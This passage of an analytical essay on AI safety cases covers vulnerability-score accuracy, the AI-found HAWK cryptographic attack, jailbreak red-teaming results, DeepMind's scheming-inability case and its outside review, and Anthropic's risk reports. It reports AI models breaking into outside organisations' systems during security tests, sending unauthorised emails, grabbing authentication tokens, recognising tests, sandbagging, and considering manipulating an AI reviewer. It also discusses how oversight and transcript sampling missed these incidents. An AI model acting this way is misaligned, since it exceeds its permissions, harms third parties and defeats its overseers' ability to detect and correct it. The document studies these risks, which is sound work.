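| Empirical Security | High EPSS (version 4) | 6% | roughly the same | 53% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2025 flaws | Highest CVSS | 5% | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 99.7% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2025 flaws | Highest EPSS | 5% | 16 of 40 (40%) | 99.2% |
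| Martinuz and Ceravolo, early 2026 flaws | Highest CVSS | 5% | 4 of 11 (36%) | 99.5% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, early 2026 flaws | Highest EPSS | 5% | 3 of 11 (27%) | 99.6% |

The first two rows come from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, written by one of EPSS's developers. A team that repairs every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more repairs half of all flaws and catches three quarters of the exploited ones, only about one and a half times as many as it would catch by choosing the same number of flaws at random. With EPSS, the team could catch about the same share while repairing an eighth as many flaws.

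That is an impressive gain, but the test is fairly easy. Empirical Security counted every flaw that attackers used in the following month, about 12,000. If these were new each month, attackers would use all of the roughly 318,000 published flaws in just over two years. Most must therefore recur from month to month, so a model can score well by predicting that attackers will keep using the same flaws.

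A safety team needs to know about weaknesses that nobody is known to have exploited yet. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested whether scores could predict which of these would be exploited, using flaws published between March 2025 and March 2026. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication and removed flaws already in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities by then. They then took the top 5 per cent by each score and checked which flaws CISA added to the catalogue over the next 180 days.

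EPSS did clearly better on the 2025 flaws, catching 16 of the 40 that were exploited, where a random choice would have caught two. In early 2026 it caught one fewer than CVSS, but that difference means little with only 11 exploited flaws. In both periods, more than half of the exploited flaws were on neither list. Combining the scores didn't help much. The two lists for 2025 together contain 3,570 different flaws and caught 19 of the 40, while a list of 3,837 chosen by EPSS alone caught 20.

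The false alarms look worse than they are, partly because only about one flaw in 960 from 2025 entered the catalogue during the test. Even a list of 1,919 flaws that included all 40 of those would have contained 1,879 false alarms, or 98 per cent. Some of the flaws counted as false alarms may have been exploited without CISA learning of it. When real cases are this rare, a team that wants to catch most of them has to accept that nearly all of its repairs will prove unnecessary.

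CVSS also gives too many flaws the same score. In the 2025 test, 3,743 flaws were tied at 9.8. The score decided only 241 of the 1,919 places, and the rest went to the tied flaws that had appeared first. Depending on how the ties were broken, CVSS could have caught from three to nine exploited flaws. A safety team has much the same problem if it marks 30 of its doubts "critical" but has time for only five.

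A ranking made on the 30th day comes too late for most of the flaws that attackers will use. By then CISA had catalogued 92 of the 2025 flaws, more than twice as many as it added in the following 180 days. One flaw, published on 19 December 2025, had an EPSS probability of 3.5 per cent after a week and 64 per cent after a month, and CISA listed it in March. The higher probability was partly a prediction and partly a reaction to news about the flaw.

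Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues are more critical of EPSS in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). They looked up the past scores of all 1,226 flaws then in CISA's catalogue. Before CISA listed them, only 19.9 per cent had ever reached a probability of 50 per cent, and another 22.4 per cent had no score at all. The missing scores are a failing, but the 50 per cent threshold is too strict. A good forecaster will seldom give a rare event even odds, and a flaw scored at 10 per cent can still belong near the top of the list. Many of the scores also came from early versions of the model. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the version released in June 2026 scores 0.633 on the developers' own measure, up from 0.514 for the previous version, where a perfect model would score 1. The new version came out too late for Martinuz and Ceravolo to test.

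The two scores differ mostly in what they measure. CVSS describes the flaw, while EPSS also uses evidence about attackers, such as published attack code. The priority numbers in an FMEA are more like CVSS. An AI developer could instead try to rank the weak points of its safeguards by what attackers are doing, but it would have far less to learn from. It has no public list of 318,000 earlier weaknesses, and nobody catalogues the ones attackers used.

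### HAWK and the value of a clean record

Cryptographers red-team their designs in public. When the US standards agency NIST wants a new cryptographic method, it invites designs, publishes them and lets anyone attack them for several years. People trust a design that survives, much as they trust an AI filter that testers have failed to get past.

HAWK was a candidate in NIST's competition for digital signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that roughly halved the strength of its keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack with about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The researcher who worked with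 it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. HAWK's designers withdrew it. Its larger versions remain impractical to attack, but restoring their intended security would mean doubling the size of the keys, and the design's main attraction was its efficiency.

Earlier researchers had partly identified the weakness. They had proved that anyone who could find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure could use it in an attack, but they had not settled whether finding one was feasible. In a safety case, that unsettled question would be an open defeater, and it turned out to be the fatal one. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A colleague who had worked on one of them thinks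 only a modest step was missing, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

No attack succeeded before July, but a reviewer who also counted near misses would have had some reason to worry. The near misses are easier to see in hindsight, though, and other candidates may have had just as many without failing.

According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The commentary adds that too few people have studied problems like the one behind HAWK for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. On this view, two years of review showed that a small number of busy experts had not found an attack, but not how the design would fare against an attacker who could read the whole literature and try every idea in it. Even the AI system nearly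 missed the weakness, since one of its agents dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

Long scrutiny may still be some evidence of security. Anthropic also had the model attack AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic and that cryptographers have been attacking since before it became a standard in 2001. The model sped up an attack on a version with seven of the ten rounds of scrambling, but the attack is still far from practical. AES also has a different kind of design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scrutiny.

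The main lesson for a safety case is that "experts attacked this and failed" is a claim about particular attackers. In the example case, the hired testers could lose their assumed advantage over novices if the novices got better tools. This is plausible because in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems.

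### Safeguards against misuse

Testers nearly always get past the safeguards on AI models if they have enough time. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. Knowing that a red team succeeded is therefore almost useless for comparing models, so recent tests mostly measure the effort required. The institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart.

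The effort needed to break a single model also varies with the type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. The talk attributes improvements to the work that companies put into safeguards, not to more capable models. If that is right, a developer can predict, at least roughly, that its weak points will be in the areas where it has invested least. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the same team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT.

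Other testers report how much an attack costs or how often it succeeds. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It reports that an attacker could break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, whereas those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, this was 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026.

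Even at a success rate of 1.4 per cent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts, if the attempts were independent. At 5.7 per cent it would take about 12. Real attempts aren't independent, since someone who fails once may fail again for the same reason. A company may also close the account long before the 50th try. Gray Swan draws its attacks from public red-teaming competitions, so an ordinary novice would probably do worse.

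### The GAO tests

The most realistic recent test came from GAO, whose investigators did not tell the companies in advance. In spring 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with an attack. They asked two about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two about damaging the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that all four provided feasible plans, each in less than 12 hours. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the investigators had been prepared to spend up to 24 working hours on each model. Every model's safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got past them every time. They then checked the plans with outside experts.

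OpenAI's figures suggest that how well safeguards appear to work depends greatly on what is counted. According to Brinsa, the company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and judged that three fell short of its policy. By that count, the safeguards worked more than 99 per cent of the time, yet the investigators still left with a usable plan. The example safety case avoids this problem by measuring how long it takes to get a whole set of harmful requests answered.

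GAO ran one test on each model and did not publish which model received which scenario, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the comparison between models and that all four companies said their products had since improved. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the models assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. A safety case usually concerns the risk that a model adds, so the time saved is the important number here. The tests had no comparison group working without AI, so they did not measure it.

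GAO's result also does not contradict FAR.AI's finding that two models withstood its attacks. FAR.AI tested different versions of the models on chemical, biological and cyber attacks, while GAO asked about bombs and the grid. If safeguards are strongest where companies have invested most, both results could be right. GAO had already described the general weakness in *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), which said that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse.

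It is much harder to say whether real attackers later used the weaknesses that red teams found. The AI Security Institute says its joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks. There seems to be no public case in which investigators traced an attack to a jailbreak that testers had already reported. The companies may have fixed the weaknesses in time, but it is equally possible that few people have tried to exploit them or that companies have not disclosed the attempts.

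Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether red teams found a weakness that was later exploited. Testers have good reason not to publish working jailbreaks, and GAO withheld its prompts for that reason. But if a terrorist later used the same weakness, nobody outside GAO and the companies could recognise the match. In software security, each flaw gets a number, so CISA can record that attackers have used it without explaining how. AI companies could number jailbreaks in the same way.

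## DeepMind's scheming safety case and its outside review

Google DeepMind has published a safety case in enough detail for outsiders to examine it closely, whereas secrecy about jailbreaks makes it hard to check what red teams foresaw. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. They consider a model working inside Google that sabotages code or research, or misleads decision-makers. This is an inability argument, so they do not have to prove that the model's aims are good, which would be harder.

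### How the steps fit together

The argument has a requirements branch and a testing branch. The requirements branch is the claim that a model with bad aims would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Top human-level stealth means that the model can escape its overseers' notice as well as the most skilled people could. Basic situational awareness means that it knows about its own circumstances and can use that knowledge. The testing branch is the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

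DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of each. In the stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but has to get past occasional checks. In the awareness test, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time, so it can finish a long task only by noticing the limit and editing its own configuration file.

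| Step | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires the ability | Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees; AI agents resemble employees and get at least as much oversight | Experts agree that it is necessary |
| The tests measure the ability | The tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would need | A model that fails the tasks lacks basic awareness |
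| The model falls short | Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people | Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the tasks |

The steps in each column are in series. If an AI agent could cause severe harm without much stealth, for example, its poor results on the stealth tests would no longer show that it was safe. The two columns are in parallel, because the conclusion follows as long as

(stealth is required and missing) or (awareness is required and missing).

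DeepMind's version makes a stronger claim, that severe harm requires both abilities. But both parts of the argument could fail for the same reason, such as the model deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Both sets of tests also mostly examine the model by itself, without the tools, memory and supporting software it would have when deployed.

### The doubts DeepMind listed

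DeepMind named many of the argument's weak points itself. Several concern the comparison between AI agents and employees:

- A model might have some other superhuman skill, such as writing code that its reviewers can't understand, and so cause harm without triggering oversight.
- It might act faster than people can respond.
- It might have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee has, and so need less stealth.
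- Oversight of AI agents might be weaker than oversight of people, especially if the agents produce large amounts of code.
- The developer might have financial reasons not to provide oversight that strong.

The others concern the tests:

- The stealth tasks might be too hard or too specific to indicate whether a model could sabotage code or research.
- The awareness tasks might have the same fault.
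- Few people had attempted the stealth tasks for comparison, and their scores varied a lot.
- On either set of tests, a model might do badly because it was sandbagging, because it recognised the test, or because the supporting software was not yet good enough to bring out its abilities.

DeepMind called these defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. It listed them without estimating how much risk each one left, so the list does not rank them. None of them was a reason to doubt the step of the argument that says severe harm requires situational awareness.

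### What the reviewers did

The outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, came out in April 2026. Six people worked on it for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft. The closest precedent they knew of was work by the evaluation group METR on Anthropic's risk reports.

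The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, developed with Rushby. It requires a justification for every step from evidence to claim, and a search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter the natural tendency of a safety case's writers to look for confirmation.

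The reviewers list 20 defeaters and credit DeepMind with already naming ten of them. Some of the new ones concern situational awareness. A model that knows little about its circumstances could still do harm if its instructions or overly broad permissions made up for what it lacked. The reviewers also described their own routes to severe harm, several of which require neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, which they rated moderately plausible, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that mistakenly has privileged credentials and open internet access, and the agent uses them to establish itself outside the company's control.

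When the team members first read the case separately, their combined notes already contained many of the doubts that they developed over the three months. The members with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more. A safety team with little time could therefore learn a lot by having several experienced people read its safety case independently.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it only as research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and does not use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. If DeepMind was only trying out a method, some of the criticisms, such as that the case lacks a hazard log and numerical risk targets, are a bit harsh, but the doubts about whether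 its reasoning works apply either way.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers turned their main objections into three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. They did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause harm.

In their counter-case on evaluations, the reviewers argue that the test results can't support such a strong claim. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check much the same thing, whether the model realises that it has to change a configuration file. Only two of the five stealth tests provide meaningful support, and two others are weak evidence against DeepMind's case. In one of those two, models steered people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time. The reviewers also object that safety-critical industries may require failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by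 testing a system from the outside. That is true, but such a standard would rule out almost any AI safety case based on tests. The criticism that the tests overlap is more useful, because DeepMind could fix that.

According to the counter-case on human oversight, DeepMind never specified the oversight that its stealth requirement depends on, including who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene and who can shut the model down. Many copies of one model may also make the same mistake at once and produce more work than people can check. If AI systems help write the monitoring software, a misaligned model could attack the oversight itself.

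According to the third counter-case, DeepMind relied too heavily on testing the product. The tests can't show that a later version will behave the same way, that the testing software is sound, that the company will maintain its oversight, or that its staff are competent to judge the results. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI safety cases in general.

### Two failures that needed no stealth

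The reviewers most directly challenge the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram of the argument lists "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had worked in the past.

The reviewers offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, one bad change got through ordinary controls without skilled deception, and the reviewers inferred that a misaligned AI would not need exceptional stealth to do similar damage.

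The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures were accidents, but if an honest mistake can get through, so can a deliberate imitation of one, and that probably takes much less than top human-level stealth. This answers an objection DeepMind could make, that a saboteur has the extra task of making a harmful change look innocent. CrowdStrike is therefore a good counter-example. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its loss was less than half of the $1 billion at which the reviewers' definition of severe harm begins. The reviewers had to write that definition themselves because the safety case did not contain one. DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as significant harm to humanity, which might exclude both incidents.

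### How strong the test evidence was

To grade the evidence, the reviewers asked whether each set of results was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. Evidence E strongly supports a claim C when the ratio

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

is well above 1. They gave grades in words because they thought that any numbers would be too subjective and that the tests overlapped too much to combine.

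The outside review found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no robust top-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and did not reliably show the awareness those tasks measure. It found only weak support for the claims that matter to the conclusion, that the model lacks the stealth and awareness it would need to scheme in real use.

The gap arises because a model with situational awareness can still fail the tasks, by giving up too soon or using the tools badly. Suppose that 95 per cent of models without situational awareness would fail, but so would 70 per cent of models with it. The likelihood ratio is 95/70, or about 1.4, so someone who started at even odds that the model lacked awareness would move only to about 58 per cent after seeing it fail.

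### Choosing the weakest part independently

The reviewers recommend that developers say which parts of their safety case they consider weakest, and that reviewers make their own choice before they see the developer's. A reviewer who has read the developer's list is likely to think about the items on it and miss others, much as the people who saw a shortened fault tree overlooked the missing branches. If both sides independently pick the same step, that is also some reason to strengthen it first, and if they differ, they can ask what one side knows or has overlooked.

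The review did not test this advice. DeepMind had not said which parts it considered weakest, and the reviewers did not assess confidence in the top claim because they thought the argument still had too many open defeaters. The London hospital groups disagreed about priorities, which suggests such comparisons would turn up differences but doesn't show which side would be right.

### How later Gemini models scored

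DeepMind ran the same tests on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It reports that the model solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and concludes that the model had not reached the threshold for concern. (The report mentions five stealth tests in one place and four in another.) The model's scores were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, though it did notably better on two awareness challenges and much worse on one stealth challenge.

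Judging by the scores alone, the claim about situational awareness weakened first, but only slightly, and neither inability claim had failed. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, says that Google reported gains for the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the combined area of AI research and misalignment. Google gave no details and called the model too inconsistent. The scores from 2025 are too old to show whether either claim holds for Google's current models.

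Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning during the tests weakens the argument more than its scores do. In an easier version of one awareness challenge, which did not count towards the results, it wrote that the task was "likely a test" of whether it would modify its own environment. In a stealth challenge, its reasoning raised the possibility that its reviewer was a language model it could manipulate. A model that can recognise a test might behave differently during it, so a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. DeepMind looked for sandbagging, partly by reading transcripts, and found none.

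The first step to weaken was therefore the inference that a model lacks an ability because it fails a test for it. DeepMind had listed sandbagging and test recognition as defeaters of this inference in 2025, and the reviewers put sandbagging first in their counter-case on evaluations. DeepMind had also partly acted on this doubt with its checks on Gemini 3 Pro, five months before the review. But it had not ranked this doubt above the others, so a reader in 2025 could not have learned from the safety case which one to watch.

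### Expired claims and claims that were always wrong

A later Gemini model could pass all the tests even if DeepMind was right about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The old result would then no longer be a reason to trust the new model. DeepMind allowed for this by limiting the case to immediate successors within four months. That period ended in about September 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro came out, and DeepMind repeated its testing on the new model.

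If the CrowdStrike outage counts as severe harm, the premise about employees was already false when DeepMind published the case ten months later. DeepMind foresaw the weakness that became more serious with newer models, but it did not list this defeater, which someone could have found in the news. One safety case is too little to show a general pattern, though the accidents at Oroville and Minneapolis also involved untested beliefs that had seemed too obvious to question.

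The claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked situational awareness is harder to classify. If the model's instructions, memory and tools could have supplied what it lacked, the claim may have been wrong from the start for the system that Google staff used, even if it was right for the model alone. A claim about a model can also become false later, without any change to the model, if someone writes better supporting software for it.

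Inability arguments are particularly likely to expire because developers are trying to build the abilities that models must lack for the arguments to hold. An agent is more useful if it understands its circumstances, can plan and can work out what other people are thinking. The stealth tests could also stop working without any visible sign, because a model that became good enough at deception could hide its ability from them. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state in advance what would invalidate it, such as a model update, a jump in test scores or a new type of use.

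The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes such a switch. While a model stays below every threshold, DeepMind accepts the risk because the model should lack the necessary abilities. Once a model has enough stealth and awareness that DeepMind can't rule out that it will significantly undermine human control, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the model's tendencies and the defences against it. A model reaches the threshold if it can get around "basic oversight mechanisms", which sounds like a lower bar than top human-level stealth, so the switch should come earlier.

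A model's tendencies matter more after that switch, because an inability argument assumes the worst about them. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports more reasoning related to scheming in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. It attributes the observed sabotage largely to excessive pursuit of goals and to excessive role-playing in scenarios the models recognised as fictional. Its tests differed from DeepMind's and measured what the models tend to do, not what they can do.

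### A safety case that inherited the argument

In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* tried to reuse DeepMind's argument for a customer. The customer, an imaginary company called RobotCorp, makes robots that work beside people and wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both this paper and the outside review, so the paper is not an independent check of the review's conclusions.

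DeepMind's argument did not transfer well to RobotCorp. It relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't get with the model. It also covered only severe harm, while RobotCorp wanted less than a 1 in 10,000 chance, over three months, of any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. Attempts to repair the argument led the team to change the decision facing RobotCorp's managers from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safety work.

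The new case makes three parallel arguments against harm through the robots' software. One is DeepMind's inability argument. Another relies on physical limits built into the robots, which would hold even if the code was bad. The third relies on checks that are supposed to catch harmful code before it enters the product. The paper's table lists 18 defeaters to the case and rates how serious each is.

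| Category | Defeaters | Rated high | Rated moderate | Other rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | 11 | 3 | 7 | 1 structural |
| Control | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 low |
| Structure of the case | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Three of the inability defeaters have a high rating. The first is that a model could recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. The second is that the stealth and awareness claims both rest on the same kind of test. The third is that tools and memory could add stealth that the tested model lacked. The "structural" defeater is that an AI might use strategies no human would, so comparing its stealth with a human's would be misleading.

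The inability leg looks by far the weakest in the table partly because it has had more scrutiny. DeepMind and the reviewers had already searched the inability argument for faults, while the control legs were new. The table also omits some doubts about the code checks that appear in the full text of the case. For example, several checking tools might all miss the same fault, and a well-disguised change might get past two independent reviewers. Two of the four defeaters listed under "control" target claims in the inability leg.

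The paper favours removing the inability leg anyway. It argues that describing an argument as flawed while still drawing confidence from it is incoherent. It also says that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A weak leg in parallel does not make the robots more dangerous, but it could persuade a manager that the other two need less work. Without the inability leg, RobotCorp would depend on its physical limits and code checks, and it has not yet gathered evidence that the code checks work.

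## Company risk reports and the incidents of 2026

The outside reviewers could test DeepMind's safety case only by examining its written argument. Anthropic's arguments about its Claude models can also be compared with how the models behaved, because the company has published risk reports since October 2025 and disclosed some of what its models did wrong in 2026. A risk report estimates how likely the company's models are to contribute to a catastrophe and defends that estimate claim by claim, much like a safety case.

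### What the reports claimed

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from the models then in use was very low but not fully negligible. By sabotage they meant harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The evaluation group METR reviewed the pilot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the nine routes to catastrophe that the pilot considered, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws in code and escape from the company's control. It also sets out three general claims about Claude Opus 4:

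- It was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

The first two are inability arguments and the third is a trustworthiness argument. The first soon became less convincing. In January 2026, three months after the pilot came out, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for at least ten hours on a security exercise that went wrong. This doesn't show that the model could work reliably for that long, but a limit of tens of minutes was no longer very reassuring.

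In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that gave the same rating, "very low but not negligible". NDTV quotes the report as saying that the model had in rare cases sent unauthorised emails, and that it had aggressively acquired authentication tokens (digital passes to other systems) during internal use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, says that the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, also sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles.

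The fullest argument is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out on 14 August. Its part on misalignment rests on eight claims.

| Claim | What Anthropic argues |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly |
| 2 | The misalignment that Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that is pervasive and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely |
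| 4 | Unnoticed severe misalignment that appears only in some situations will probably do little harm |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3 |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough of the possible threats |
| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low |

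Claim 7 is welcome, because most of the accidents in the earlier sections exposed a gap that nobody had claimed to have closed. Anthropic also names four limitations. The models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as the models grow. They may recognise tests more often than it believes. Misalignment that appears only in some situations may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

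Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It kept its rating of the risk that AI will automate AI research at "low", but with less conviction, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic's reason, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), is that its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in the models.

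### METR's doubts

METR agreed with the pilot's conclusion but not with all of its reasoning. The second claim depended on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. METR mostly accepted that a complicated scheme by Opus 4 would show up there, but thought the model might not need to write down a simple misaligned thought. In theory, Opus 4 could do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. The pilot's claims about the model's tendencies and about monitoring might therefore be too confident. METR rated this issue significant, its middle grade between minor and critical.

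METR also complained that the pilot did not identify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. In the terms used here, Anthropic had listed its evidence without ranking it. The final version of METR's review ranks its objections, with no critical issues, three significant ones and nine minor ones. An earlier version had six significant and 17 minor issues, and the numbers fell partly because Anthropic revised the pilot in response.

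When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March 2026, it disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, the tests and audits in which a developer looks for misaligned behaviour before release. METR thought the assessment might not be sensitive enough, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It still agreed the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

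In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside organisations' systems during a test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. METR's statement was accurate because it concerned public use, but it was less reassuring than it looked, since "no major incident" meant only that nobody had found one.

METR was more critical of the February argument about automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. After the August report, METR got much more access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

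The August section on misalignment got a lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers had no independent way to find an incident that Anthropic had missed.

### Four break-ins during tests

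On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in its alignment assessment of the incidents, published on 9 September.

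The immediate cause in all four cases was a misconfiguration that left the test environments, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet. Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and had told it that it had no internet access.

| Model | Consequence | How the model treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
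| Early Opus 4.6 (January) | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and took data | Accepted that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
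| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually realised that the target was real and stopped |

Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. Neither of the two companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the January case because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

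Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling was unlikely to be enough, because the four incidents involved only seven runs (Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them). If the company had reviewed one in ten transcripts, chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the seven runs would have been 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. With one in a hundred, it would have been about 7 per cent. The reviewer would also have had to recognise the attack as real.

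In early April, Anthropic made hardening its own systems a company-wide goal. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", where it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. The work began after the January break-in, and the earliest of the other three dates from April. The effort resembles the inspections of the I-35W bridge, where engineers worked seriously on a real danger while a different part was failing.

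It is not known whether anyone had warned Anthropic about the test environments. A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, includes this among the questions the company had not fully answered. If a warning turned up in an overlooked email, the verdict would change from "nobody listed it" to "somebody listed it and nobody acted".

### Filters that were not running

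The August report also disclosed a failure that did not depend on what a model did. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and judge its answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with the models.

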